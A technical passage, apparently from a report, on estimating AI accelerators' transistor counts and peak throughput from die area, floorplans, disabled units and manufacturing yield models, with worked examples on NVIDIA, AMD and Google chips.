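To get from area to a number of transistors, an analyst uses a simple formula:

**transistor count = effective density × die area**

Effective density is the average number of transistors per square millimetre over the finished die, including its empty and sparsely filled parts. The formula is exact, but analysts rarely know the effective density of a chip whose transistor count is unpublished. They usually start from the nominal density, which is the density the process allows in tightly packed logic. The US export rules contain a similar formula.

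Ahmad and Wagner derive nominal density from the dimensions of two common circuits. They give a weight of 60 per cent to a NAND gate, a simple logic circuit with four transistors, and 40 per cent to a flip-flop, which stores one bit. Designers arrange both in rows of fixed height. On SMIC's N+3 process, Ahmad and Wagner measured a row height of 228 nm and a gate pitch (the distance between neighbouring transistor gates) of 57 nm.

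A NAND gate is typically three gate pitches wide, so it takes up 3 × 57 × 228 square nanometres. That works out at about 102.6 million transistors per square millimetre. A flip-flop with 32 transistors across 19 gate pitches gives 129.6 million. The weighted average is

0.6 × 102.6 + 0.4 × 129.6 = 113.4 million per square millimetre,

which matches the density that Ahmad and Wagner report. TSMC's N6 process has the same gate pitch but a row height of 240 nm, and the same calculation gives 107.7 million, again their figure.

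The nominal density of TSMC's original 7 nm process is usually given as about 91 million transistors per square millimetre. The A100 has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, or about 66 million per square millimetre, which is 28 per cent less. Multiplying the A100's area by the nominal density would give 75 billion transistors, 39 per cent too many.

The H100 falls short by a similar proportion. Its effective density is 98 million transistors per square millimetre, against a nominal 138 million or so for TSMC's 5 nm generation, which includes the H100's 4N process. However, this discount of roughly 30 per cent does not apply to every company's chips. On 7 nm processes, AMD's MI100 has only 34 million transistors per square millimetre, while Tesla's D1 accelerator has 78 million. Estimating the MI100's transistor count from the A100's density would give almost twice the true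 number.

### Why finished dies differ from the nominal figure

WikiChip's *Transistor Density* advises against comparing product families by effective density and lists reasons their densities differ, including wiring, performance targets, layout method and the mix of components on the die.

Nominal density is the density a chip would have if its logic circuits sat edge to edge. In practice, designers leave gaps where the wires would otherwise be too crowded, and Ahmad and Wagner note that wiring ultimately limits a design's density. Designers also choose larger circuits where they need speed. TSMC's N6 process offers compact circuits with two fins (the raised strips of silicon that carry the current) per transistor, and larger, faster ones with three. Ahmad and Wagner found the compact circuits in the Helio G99, where low cost matters more than speed. A data-centre chip may need more of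 the larger ones.

Analogue circuits lower the average transistor density further. Connections to memory stacks and to other chips need large transistors to drive signals off the die, and these transistors shrink much less from one process to the next than logic does.

On-chip memory can instead raise a chip's average transistor density. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the smallest memory cell on N+3 takes up 0.026 square micrometres. With six transistors per cell, that is about 231 million transistors per square millimetre, twice the nominal density of logic. Finished memory arrays also need circuits for reading and writing, so the Kirin 9030's largest caches reach only about two-thirds of that density. At 150 to 160 million transistors per square millimetre, they are still denser than the nominal figure for logic.

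A chip with a large memory can have a high transistor count but comparatively little arithmetic hardware. For example, Graphcore's GC200 accelerator has 900 megabytes of on-chip memory. At six transistors per bit, the memory cells account for about 43 billion of the chip's 59.4 billion transistors.

Makers also count transistors in different ways. A designer may draw one large transistor as several small ones side by side, and the total depends on whether the company counts each one. For its 2011 Sandy Bridge processor, Intel reported 995 million transistors in the circuit diagram and 1.16 billion in the layout. Published counts can also be wrong. In 2011, AMD corrected the figure for its Bulldozer processor from 2 billion to 1.2 billion.

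Huawei's figure of 155 million transistors per square millimetre for the Kirin 9030 Pro probably follows a different convention too. It is 37 per cent above the nominal density that Ahmad and Wagner calculated for the process. The chip could barely reach 155 million even if its whole die consisted of its densest caches.

### Scaling from a known chip

Once analysts have a transistor count, they can scale up or down from a chip whose throughput they know:

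**throughput of new chip = throughput of known chip × ratio of transistors × ratio of clocks**

This assumes that both chips perform the same number of operations per transistor per cycle. To predict the H100 from the A100, the calculation is

312 × (80 / 54.2) × (1.83 / 1.41) ≈ 598 TFLOP/s.

The published figure is 989, so the estimate is 40 per cent too low. The main reason is that NVIDIA redesigned the tensor cores. Each H100 multiprocessor does twice as much matrix arithmetic per cycle as one in the A100, but the transistor count per enabled multiprocessor rose only 21 per cent, from 502 million to 606 million.

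Knowing about the redesign would help, but doubling the estimate to account for it gives 1,195 TFLOP/s, which is 21 per cent too high. The transistor ratio already includes the transistors NVIDIA added to widen the tensor cores, so doubling counts part of the improvement twice.

The same formula gives mixed results for other pairs of chips. The estimate for the B200 assumes that it runs at the same clock speed as the H100.

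| Known chip | Chip to predict | Predicted TFLOP/s | Published TFLOP/s | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | NVIDIA A100 | 296 | 312 | −5% |
| NVIDIA A100 | NVIDIA H100 SXM | 598 | 989 | −40% |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | NVIDIA B200 | 2,571 | 2,250 | +14% |
| NVIDIA A100 | AMD MI100 | 157 | 185 | −15% |
| NVIDIA A100 | Tesla D1 | 408 | 362 | +13% |
| NVIDIA A100 | Graphcore GC200 | 323 | 250 | +29% |
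| NVIDIA A100 | Google TPU v4 | 94 | 275 | −66% |

Four of the seven estimates are within about 15 per cent, which is good for a method that needs only two numbers about the new chip. But the other three miss by 29, 40 and 66 per cent, and an analyst could not have predicted these larger errors from the transistor counts or clocks. Large errors also occur when comparing chips from the same manufacturer, since the H100 estimate is one of the worst.

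The estimate for the A100 is accurate partly by luck. NVIDIA doubled the matrix arithmetic per multiprocessor in that generation as well, but it raised the chip's transistor count by a factor of 2.6, and the two changes happened to match. The estimate is worst for the TPU v4 because Google built that chip mainly for matrix multiplication. The A100 also has to support scientific computing, so some of its transistors go to general-purpose cores.

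### Compute density across makers

Another way to estimate a new chip's throughput is to multiply its die area or transistor count by a known chip's throughput per square millimetre or per transistor. The table below gives both ratios for eleven accelerators. The throughput figures and transistor counts come from the manufacturers, and NVIDIA's throughput figure for Rubin is preliminary. The area for AMD's MI300X is an analysts' estimate that includes all of its logic dies. For the B300's area, the table uses the lithography limit. Google says only that the TPU v4's die is smaller than 600 square millimetres.

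| Chip | Process | Area, mm² | Transistors, billion | Peak TFLOP/s | TFLOP/s per mm² | TFLOP/s per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 826 | 54.2 | 312 | 0.38 | 5.8 |
| AMD MI100 (2020) | 7 nm | 750 | 25.6 | 185 | 0.25 | 7.2 |
| Graphcore GC200 (2020) | 7 nm | 823 | 59.4 | 250 | 0.30 | 4.2 |
| Google TPU v4 (2021) | 7 nm | under 600 | 22 | 275 | over 0.46 | 12.5 |
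| Tesla D1 (2021) | 7 nm | 645 | 50 | 362 | 0.56 | 7.2 |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM (2022) | 4N (5 nm generation) | 814 | 80 | 989 | 1.21 | 12.4 |
| Microsoft Maia 100 (2023) | 5 nm | 820 | 105 | 800 | 0.98 | 7.6 |
| AMD MI300X (2023) | 5 and 6 nm | about 2,400 | 153 | 1,307 | 0.54 | 8.5 |
| NVIDIA B300 (2025) | 4NP (5 nm generation) | at most 1,716 | 208 | 2,250 | at least 1.31 | 10.8 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 3 and 6 nm | not given | 185 | 2,517 | – | 13.6 |
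| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 3 nm | not given | 336 | 4,000 | – | 11.9 |

Within the 7 nm group, compute density ranges from 0.25 to 0.56 TFLOP/s per square millimetre, so an analyst who knew only a chip's process and area could misestimate its throughput by more than a factor of two. Throughput per billion transistors varies even more, from 4.2 TFLOP/s for the GC200, most of whose transistors store data, to 12.5 TFLOP/s for the TPU v4.

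More transistors don't always mean more throughput, even on similar processes. Microsoft's Maia 100 has almost the same die area as the H100 and 31 per cent more transistors, but its peak throughput is 19 per cent lower.

The MI300X's compute density depends on which dies are included in its area. AMD stacks eight compute dies on top of four larger dies that hold cache and input-output circuits. The compute dies measure about 920 square millimetres in total. The density is about 1.4 when only the compute dies are counted, similar to the B300's, and 0.54 when all the logic silicon is counted, close to that of the much older Tesla D1. Both figures are correct, but an analyst comparing chips has to use the same definition for each one.

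NVIDIA's throughput per transistor roughly doubled between the A100 and the H100 and has changed little since. Scaling from the B300 to Rubin by transistor count alone gives 3,635 TFLOP/s, 9 per cent below the published 4,000. NVIDIA has put much of its recent effort into shorter number formats. The B300 has the same transistor count and 16-bit rate as the B200, but its dense 4-bit rate is about 50 per cent higher, which an analyst couldn't have inferred from die area or transistor count.

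The choice of reference chip can more than double an estimate. For the fictional accelerator with a 600-square-millimetre die, the H100's compute density gave about 730 TFLOP/s. The Maia 100's density would give 585, and the MI300X's, calculated over all its logic silicon, would give only 327, well below the 550 that the tester measured.

### A statistical model from 2022

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a model to data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, rather than scaling from one chip. They wanted to forecast when GPU progress would reach the physical limits of small transistors, but their model can also be used to estimate a GPU's peak 32-bit rate. The estimate covers the general-purpose cores and leaves out tensor cores.

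Hobbhahn and Besiroglu started with 21 features that might predict performance and kept six: the number of cores, the process size in nanometres, the clock speed, and the memory's size, clock speed and bandwidth. They dropped transistor count because they saw it as a consequence of process size, and die area because they thought larger dies mostly reflect more cores.

Two of the six features gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. The resulting formula is

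log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm).

According to this model, doubling the number of cores raises throughput by 89 per cent, and halving the process size with the same number of cores raises it by 32 per cent. The model accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of performance. The number of cores alone accounts for 93.6 per cent, and process size alone for 50.8 per cent. Using all six features raises the share from 95 per cent to only 96.8 per cent.

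The fit overstates how accurately the formula would estimate a single unknown chip. The data cover 15 years in which GPU performance grew enormously, so a model can explain nearly all of the variation and still be far off for a particular GPU. For the A100, with 6,912 cores on a 7 nm process, the formula gives 18.2 TFLOP/s, 7 per cent below the published 19.5. For the H100 SXM, which came out after the period the data cover, it gives 52 TFLOP/s if the process counts as 4 nm, compared with the published 67.

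Process size is the weaker of the two variables because it is largely a marketing name. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu called it "a made-up term" but found that it correlated closely with the measured dimensions of transistors. An early critic argued that they should have used transistor density, which is available for many past processes. The H100 is made on TSMC's 4N process, which belongs to the 5 nm generation, and entering 5 instead of 4 lowers the prediction for the chip from 52 to 47 TFLOP/s.

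The model forecast that GPUs would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 TFLOP/s of 32-bit arithmetic. It didn't allow for stacked designs, a limitation Epoch AI noted. It also left out tensor cores, which matters more for AI accelerators. The V100's dense 16-bit tensor rate is 8 times its general-purpose 32-bit rate, the A100's is 16 times and the H100's about 15 times, so an analyst who predicted the general-purpose rate perfectly would still have to guess the multiplier.

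## How much of the die does no arithmetic

Compute density varies between chips partly because arithmetic units fill only a small part of a die. On the accelerators discussed below, they take up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the area, and memory, wiring, control logic and connections to other chips take up the rest. An analyst who knows how much area each part uses can estimate a chip's throughput by subtracting the non-compute area and dividing the remainder by the area of one MAC unit.

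### A walk across the floorplan

A floorplan is a map of the circuits on a die. On the floorplan of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, multiprocessors cover most of the area. Each A100 multiprocessor has four tensor cores, 64 general-purpose cores, 256 kilobytes of registers, 192 kilobytes of local memory and four schedulers, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

The tensor cores contain the MAC units. Registers hold the numbers the arithmetic units are about to use. *Virgo* (2024) describes how tensor cores take their matrices directly from registers. The A100's full die, with 128 multiprocessors, has 32 megabytes of registers. Local memory stores small blocks of a matrix so the multiprocessor can reuse them without fetching again. The schedulers decide which instruction runs next.

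General-purpose cores handle work other than matrix multiplication, such as applying a function to every entry of a matrix. Gaming GPUs also have circuits for drawing images, which data-centre GPUs mostly omit. Google's TPU v4 has special-purpose blocks called SparseCores, which speed up recommendation and language models that look up entries in large tables. The SparseCores take up 5 per cent of the chip's area, according to TechInsights' *Google Discloses TPUv4 Details*.

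All the multiprocessors share a large cache, which they reach through a dense network of wires and switches. Memory interfaces line the edges of the die. Each consists of a controller, which schedules memory requests, and a physical interface (PHY), whose partly analogue circuits send and receive the electrical signals. Links to other accelerators and the host computer also need PHYs.

Systolic arrays need less control logic than a general-purpose processor because data moves through them in a fixed pattern. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) adds that a 256×256 array uses each number it fetches more than 100 times, which reduces the demands on registers and memory.

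### Shares measured on real dies

*DICE* (2026) notes that few public breakdowns of die area exist for commercial GPUs. It compares photographs of two NVIDIA gaming chips from the same generation, only one of which has tensor cores and ray-tracing circuits. The difference in multiprocessor area indicates how much room those two features take up together.

*Accelerator Codesign as Non-Linear Optimization* (2017) gives areas measured from photographs of NVIDIA's GTX 980, a 2014 gaming GPU with a 398-square-millimetre die. The memory controllers, input-output circuits and graphics front end take up about 103 square millimetres, or 26 per cent of the die. One arithmetic core, without its registers, measures 0.043 square millimetres, so the chip's 2,048 cores take up about 88 square millimetres, or 22 per cent.

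*Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) gives the layout of Occamy, an open-source research processor with two 73-square-millimetre dies. Groups of processor clusters cover 39 per cent of each die, the memory interface 25 per cent and the link to the other die 11 per cent. Clusters fill 83 per cent of each group, and processor cores fill 44 per cent of each cluster. The cores therefore cover about 14 per cent of the die (0.39 × 0.83 × 0.44), and that area still includes some control logic. The interfaces take a large share partly because the dies are small, since a memory stack needs about the same interface whatever the size of the die.

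Google's TPUv4i, a version of the TPU v4 for running trained models, has a die of just under 400 square millimetres. Its shared memory covers 28 per cent of the die, according to the floorplan caption reproduced in the blog post *from Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google’s TPUv4i*. The Next Platform's *Deep Dive On Google’s Exascale TPUv4 AI Systems* (2022) estimated that doubling the chip's arrays and caches, with some smaller additions, would enlarge the die to about 563 square millimetres. A second copy of the shared memory would take 112 of the extra 163 square millimetres, leaving at most 51 for a second set of arrays. The existing arrays should therefore cover no more than 13 per cent of the die.

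### The LLMCompass area model

In *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2023) presented LLMCompass, a program that estimates an accelerator's speed, area and cost from a description of its parts. They took transistor counts for arithmetic units from open-source designs and manufactured chips, and calculated the area of registers and caches with existing models of memory circuits. They measured the memory interfaces and chip-to-chip links on annotated die photographs of the A100 and AMD's MI210.

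The calculated parts did not add up to the areas in the photographs, because makers don't disclose much of the control logic and wiring. Zhang and colleagues divided the missing area among the multiprocessors and among their lanes (a lane is a quarter of an A100 multiprocessor, with one tensor core), then averaged the results for the two chips. Their component table includes these values for a 7 nm process:

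| Component | Transistors | Area, mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating-point unit | 685,300 | 0.0071 |
| 32-bit integer unit | 177,000 | 0.0018 |
| Overhead per lane | 996,200 | 0.0103 |
| Overhead per multiprocessor | 44.3 million | 0.46 |
| Controller for one HBM2e stack | 553 million | 5.74 |
| PHY for one HBM2e stack | not given | 10.45 |

The interface to a single memory stack covers 16.2 square millimetres, enough room for about 2,300 of the 64-bit units.

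For the components it covers, LLMCompass's estimate was off by 5.1 per cent for the A100's die and 8.1 per cent for the MI210's. The peer-reviewed version, *LLMCompass* (2024), has the same component areas and errors. The model would probably be less accurate on other chips, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the overheads to the same two dies they tested it on. The transistor counts and areas in their table imply a density of about 96 million transistors per square millimetre for every component, which is close to the nominal density of the process and well above the A100's average of 66 million.

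Zhang and colleagues give the division of the A100's die only as a chart, but the areas of their hypothetical designs give approximate numbers. One design has half the multiprocessors and half the shared cache of the full A100 die, with the same memory interfaces and links, and measures 478 square millimetres, compared with 826 for the full die. The difference of 348 is half the area of the multiprocessors and cache, so together they take up 696, and the interfaces and links take up the other 130. Comparing designs with larger or smaller memories gives the area of the caches in the same way. The table combines these results with the component areas. It assumes six memory interfaces and applies the lane overhead to each of the 32 positions in a lane's scheduler, as the description of the method implies.

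| Region of the full A100 die | Area, mm² | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores, general-purpose cores and registers | 304 | 37% |
| Control logic in the lanes | 170 | 21% |
| Local memory | 63 | 8% |
| Wiring and other overhead per multiprocessor | 59 | 7% |
| Shared cache | 100 | 12% |
| Memory interfaces | 97 | 12% |
| Links to other chips and the host | 33 | 4% |

Another hypothetical design helps to separate the tensor cores from the rest of the first row. It has twice as many MAC units as the full A100 die, half as much of everything else in the lanes, and ordinary memory chips in place of HBM. Its total area is 787 square millimetres, of which the local memory, shared cache, multiprocessor overhead and links account for about 288. That leaves 499 for the lanes and the new memory interfaces. If M is the area of the A100's tensor cores, the rest of its lanes take up 474 − M, so

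2M + (474 − M) / 2 ≤ 499, which gives M ≤ 175 square millimetres.

The tensor cores therefore cover at most about 21 per cent of the A100's die. All the model's errors carry over to this figure, and the true share is lower because the new memory interfaces also take up some space.

### What counts as compute on the B200

Scheffler and colleagues also split the area of NVIDIA's B200, to compare it with Ogopogo, a 7 nm processor they have designed but not built. They list 737 of the two dies' 1,600 square millimetres as compute area, or 46 per cent, but don't define compute area. A note to their table describes the source only as a "publicly available B200 render", which means an illustration of the chip, not a photograph.

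The table that lists 737 square millimetres of the B200 as compute seems to define compute broadly. It also lists 57 per cent of Occamy, a chip designed by the team that made the table, as compute, although the groups of clusters cover only 39 per cent of that die and the cores about 14 per cent. The 57 per cent probably includes the switches that connect the groups. The B200 figure most likely covers whole multiprocessors, with their registers, local memory and control logic. An analyst can use it as an upper limit on the arithmetic area, but dividing it by the area of a MAC unit would greatly overstate throughput.

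### Estimating throughput from the bottom up

To turn a floorplan into a throughput figure, an analyst starts with the whole die, subtracts everything outside the processor cores and estimates how many MAC units fit into the arithmetic part of what is left:

**peak throughput = 2 × clock frequency × (die area − interfaces − links − shared cache) × arithmetic share of a core ÷ area of one MAC unit**

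The TPUv4i is a good test because its throughput is known. The Next Platform reports four 128×128 arrays at 1.05 GHz, which gives 138 TFLOP/s. An estimate that doesn't count the arrays can start from the die's area of 400 square millimetres. Shared memory covers 28 per cent of the die, and interfaces and links take another 16 per cent, assuming the share LLMCompass implies for the A100. This leaves about 225 square millimetres for the processor core.

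The arithmetic share of a core is harder to find. *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits* (Nikonov and Young, 2019) estimates the area of many proposed AI circuits by starting with the basic parts and doubling the area for overhead at each level. If one doubling applies to the multiplying circuit and another to the core around it, a quarter of the core is arithmetic. A third doubling for the whole chip would make arithmetic an eighth of the chip. The factors of two are round-number assumptions, not measurements, but an eighth is close to the shares for Occamy and the TPUv4i.

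Zhang and colleagues don't give the area of a 16-bit MAC unit, so we estimate it from their 64-bit unit, which occupies 0.0071 square millimetres. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, and an adder's grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits. A 16-bit unit should therefore occupy between a sixteenth and a quarter of the area of a 64-bit unit. The geometric midpoint is an eighth, or 0.00089 square millimetres. The next table applies the same assumptions to the TPUv4i and the A100.

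| Step | TPUv4i | A100, full die |
|---|---|---|
| Die area, mm² | 400 | 826 |
| Minus interfaces and links | 63 | 130 |
| Minus shared memory or cache | 112 | 100 |
| Left for processor cores | 225 | 596 |
| Arithmetic, at one quarter | 56 | 149 |
| MAC units, at 0.00089 mm² each | 63,000 | 167,000 |
| Clock, GHz | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| Estimated peak, TFLOP/s | 133 | 472 |
| True peak with every unit enabled, TFLOP/s | 138 | 370 |
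| Error | −4% | +28% |

The close result for the TPUv4i is partly luck. Using a sixteenth of the 64-bit unit's area instead of an eighth would have given 266 TFLOP/s, and using a quarter would have given 66. For the A100, the same two fractions give 945 and 236. The A100 estimate is 51 per cent above the 312 TFLOP/s of the chip as sold, partly because NVIDIA switches off 20 of its 128 multiprocessors.

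The size of the MAC unit is the weakest input, and a die photograph of a similar chip would improve it most. The upper limits on arithmetic area derived earlier constrain it somewhat, to at most 0.0013 square millimetres per MAC unit on the A100 and 0.0008 on the TPUv4i. An estimate of 0.0018, a quarter of the area of the 64-bit unit, is therefore too large for either chip.

### Why the arithmetic share varies

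A chip's intended use affects how much arithmetic capacity its designers include. A chip running a language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer piece by piece and spends most of that time waiting for data from memory. Zhang and colleagues simulated a design with a quarter of the full A100 die's arithmetic capacity and 57.8 per cent of its area. It took 3.25 times as long to process the prompt but only 0.1 per cent longer to generate each piece of the answer.

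Training consists largely of big matrix multiplications, so it benefits more from extra multiply-accumulate (MAC) units than inference (running finished models) does. A company designing a chip only for inference can therefore use some of the arithmetic area for memory or make the die smaller. The TPU v4, which Google also uses for training, has twice as many MAC arrays as the inference-only TPUv4i on a die at most one and a half times as large.

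Some accelerators keep most of a model's data on the chip itself. Cerebras's WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. At six transistors per bit, the memory cells account for about 2.1 trillion of its four trillion transistors. Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes, which would take up about 40 per cent of its 26.8 billion transistors at the same rate. Neither chip uses HBM, so neither needs area for HBM interfaces, but an estimate based on the A100's floorplan would still leave too little room for memory.

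Circuits for scientific computing also take up space. The full A100 die has 4,096 separate 64-bit units, which cover 29 square millimetres, or 3.5 per cent of the die, at the unit size LLMCompass gives. The tensor cores need more circuits for their own 64-bit mode. NVIDIA has since reduced 64-bit tensor throughput. The Blackwell GPU in its GB200 module has 0.6 times that of the H100, according to *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026), even though it has about twice as much silicon.

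Removing features that AI doesn't need can make up for an older process, at least in simulation. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a 12 nm design without the large register files and 64-bit units of a GPU. It reaches 324 TFLOP/s on 498 square millimetres. Per cycle and per square millimetre, it does about as much arithmetic as the A100, although the same logic needs 2.5 times as much area at 12 nm as at 7 nm. But nobody has built the chip, and its assumed clock of 2.4 GHz is faster than any of the large accelerators compared earlier run at.

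Designers can also move non-compute silicon to separate dies on an older and cheaper process, as AMD did with the MI300X. This raises the arithmetic share of the compute dies but not of the whole package. An analyst who subtracted interfaces and cache from the area of the compute dies alone would be subtracting area that is on the other dies.

### Why some parts shrink less than others

The bottom-up method becomes less reliable when the reference chip and the new chip come from different process nodes. The first lesson in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google’s TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) is that semiconductor technology progresses unequally. This is true of energy use as well as area. Between 45 nm and 7 nm, the energy efficiency of on-chip memory improved by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4 and that of multipliers by 2.1 to 3.2, according to kevins981's notes on the paper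 (*#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, 2021).

Logic shrinks well because its transistors only have to switch other transistors a short distance away. A memory cell is harder to shrink because its six transistors must stay balanced to hold a bit reliably, and random differences between transistors matter more as they get smaller. Engineers also already pack memory cells much more tightly than logic, so there is less wasted space to remove.

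Interfaces barely shrink from one node to the next, because they need large analogue transistors and a memory standard fixes their signal voltages. LLMCompass therefore keeps the area of a PHY constant and scales only the controller. Occamy gives this assumption some support. Its interface to one HBM2E stack takes up about 18 square millimetres at 12 nm, compared with LLMCompass's 16 at 7 nm, though the two estimates come from different designs.

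If the full A100 die were moved to a 5 nm process, its size would depend on how much each part shrinks. *Defying Moore* uses relative areas of 0.40 for 7 nm and 0.22 for 5 nm, so logic would shrink to 55 per cent of its old area. If the whole die shrank that much, it would measure 454 square millimetres. If the caches shrank only to 75 per cent and the PHYs and links did not shrink at all, it would measure about 530 square millimetres, and the share of interfaces and links would rise from 16 to 22 per cent.

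If all parts of the chip shrank equally, a die of the old size would hold 1.82 times as many MAC units. With uneven shrinking, the factor is about 1.56 if caches and interfaces grow along with the arithmetic. If the designers keep the old number of memory interfaces and links, the die has room for 1.71 times as many units, but each unit gets less data from memory. NVIDIA's H100 has about 1.5 times as many transistors per square millimetre as its A100, which is closest to the lowest of these estimates.

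The choice of scaling factor can change the outcome of a comparison. Scheffler and colleagues divided the B200's compute density by about 1.58 to convert it to 7 nm and concluded that Ogopogo's was 19 per cent higher. With the logic factor of 1.82 from *Defying Moore*, Ogopogo's lead would double to 38 per cent.

The estimate for the fictional accelerator with a 600-square-millimetre die is also sensitive to how much the MAC units shrink from 7 nm. With the A100's shares for interfaces and cache, a quarter of the remaining area for arithmetic and a clock of 1.53 GHz, the estimate is about 680 TFLOP/s if the units shrink by a factor of 1.82 and about 560 if they shrink by a factor of 1.5. Both values lie between the measured 550 and the ceiling of 795, but uncertainty about the size of a MAC unit could by itself halve or double either one.

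## Disabled units, defects and yield

An estimate based on silicon area, like the bottom-up one for the A100, includes arithmetic units that the maker has disabled. Makers disable units on most large accelerators, mainly because many large dies have at least one manufacturing defect.

### Units on the die and units in use

The A100's die has eight clusters of 16 multiprocessors, or 128 in total. The chip as sold has one cluster and four other multiprocessors disabled, which leaves 108. The H100's die has eight clusters of 18, or 144 in total, and the SXM version has 132 active.

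AMD calls its processor blocks compute units and spreads them over eight dies. Each compute die in the MI300X has 40 compute units, of which 38 are active and two are "disabled for yield management", according to AMD's white paper on that generation. In the newer MI355X, AMD enables 32 of the 36 on each die. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s CDNA 4 Architecture Announcement* lists 74 of 80 multiprocessors as enabled on each of the two dies in NVIDIA's B200.

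| Chip | Blocks enabled | Blocks on the silicon | Share disabled | Throughput error from counting every block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 108 | 128 | 16% | +19% |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 132 | 144 | 8% | +9% |
| NVIDIA H100 PCIe | 114 | 144 | 21% | +26% |
| NVIDIA B200 | 148 | 160 | 8% | +8% |
| AMD MI300X | 304 | 320 | 5% | +5% |
| AMD MI355X | 256 | 288 | 11% | +13% |

An analyst who has counted the blocks in a photograph but doesn't know how many are enabled could subtract about 10 per cent from the count. For five of the six chips above, this would bring the throughput estimate within about 7 per cent of the true value. For the sixth, the H100 PCIe, the estimate would still be 14 per cent too high.

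The full count of units is harder to find than the enabled count, because buyers don't need it. AMD says the MI455X of 2026 has 256 "active" work group processors, the blocks that replaced its compute units. The word "active" suggests that the dies contain spares.

Makers also disable memory interfaces and cache. The A100 and the 80-gigabyte H100 each use five of six possible memory stacks and five-sixths of their shared cache (40 of 48 megabytes on the A100 and 50 of 60 on the H100). The matching fractions suggest that NVIDIA turns off a memory interface together with the cache that serves it. Disabling these parts doesn't affect peak throughput. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) describes a 94-gigabyte H100 SXM with all six stacks and the same 132 multiprocessors and 989 TFLOP/s as the 80-gigabyte version.

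### Reasons for switching units off

Making a die takes hundreds of steps, and a speck of dust or a badly formed wire at any of them can break a circuit. If the break is inside one multiprocessor, the maker can disable it and still sell the die. The maker tests each die and sorts it by what works, which is called binning. Buyers expect every H100 SXM to perform alike, so NVIDIA has to choose a number of multiprocessors that most dies can reach and disable the extra ones on better dies, which means that many of the disabled units in shipped chips work.

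A die that fails one product's requirements may still meet those of another. The SXM version of NVIDIA's H100 needs 132 multiprocessors, and the PCIe version needs 114. A die with one defective cluster has at most 126 multiprocessors in the other seven, so it can be used in the PCIe version but not the SXM version. NVIDIA specifies eight clusters for the SXM version and "7 or 8" for the PCIe version.

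Zhang and colleagues simulated an A100-like design with half the cores and half the on-chip memory, and found that it kept 95.3 per cent of the full die's performance when running a language model. They propose that makers could sell dies they now discard as separate products for inference.

AMD says the four spare compute units on each MI355X die help it raise the operating frequency as well as the yield. Transistors on the same die vary slightly, so some units need a higher voltage than others to reach a given clock speed. Disabling the worst units lets the rest run faster within the same power limit. The rates in AMD's white paper imply a clock of 2.4 GHz for the MI355X, compared with 2.1 GHz for the MI300X. The MI355X has 16 per cent fewer compute units but only 4 per cent less throughput on general 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, for which each unit does the same work per cycle on both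 chips.

A maker can also save power by lowering the clock of the units instead of disabling them. The H100 NVL has the same 132 enabled multiprocessors as the SXM version, but its dense 16-bit peak is only 835 TFLOP/s, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026). That rate requires a clock of 1.54 GHz, compared with 1.83 GHz for the SXM version. An analyst who counted the enabled units correctly but used the SXM version's clock would overstate the NVL's throughput by 18 per cent.

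Some chips have units disabled to meet a legal limit. NVIDIA's H20, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, is the best-known example.

### What share of dies has no defects

Yield is the share of manufactured dies that can be sold. To calculate it, engineers start with the defect density D, the average number of circuit-breaking defects per square centimetre. The simplest model assumes that defects land at random and independently of one another.

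Suppose a die of area A is divided into n tiny squares. The average number of defects on the whole die is AD, so each square has a defect with probability of about AD/n. The die is free of defects only if every square is, which has the probability (1 − AD/n)ⁿ. As the squares get smaller and n grows, this approaches

**Y = exp(−A × D)**

This is the Poisson yield formula, named after the probability distribution for independent random events. For the H100's 814 square millimetres, or 8.14 square centimetres, and 0.1 defects per square centimetre,

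Y = exp(−8.14 × 0.1) = exp(−0.814) = 0.443.

About 44 per cent of the dies have no defects.

The Poisson formula tends to underestimate the yield of large dies because real defects cluster, and several defects on the same die ruin only that die. A faulty machine may spoil one batch of wafers and leave the next one clean, and the edge of a wafer often has more defects than the centre. If half of all wafers had no defects and the other half had 0.2 per square centimetre, the average density would still be 0.1, but 60 per cent of the dies would be free of defects instead of the 44 per cent the formula gives.

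In 1964 the engineer B. T. Murphy proposed averaging the Poisson formula over a range of defect densities. If the density varies between zero and 2D, with values near D the most common (a triangular distribution), the average yield is

**Y = [(1 − exp(−A × D)) / (A × D)]²**

The negative-binomial formula lets engineers adjust the amount of clustering to fit a factory's own data:

**Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)**

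A small α means strong clustering, and as α increases the result approaches the Poisson yield. The model is based on a gamma distribution of defect densities, which is skewed, so a few wafers or regions can be much worse than average. The next table uses an α of 2 for an 814-square-millimetre die.

| Defects per cm² | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 67% | 69% |
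| 0.10 | 44% | 47% | 51% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 14% | 20% |

The Poisson and negative binomial formulas give similar yields when defects are rare, but at 0.3 defects per square centimetre the negative binomial with an α of 2 gives more than twice the yield of the Poisson. An analyst who takes a defect density from someone else should therefore find out which formula produced it. For example, a 44 per cent yield on this die implies a density of 0.10 under the Poisson formula but 0.12 under the negative binomial.

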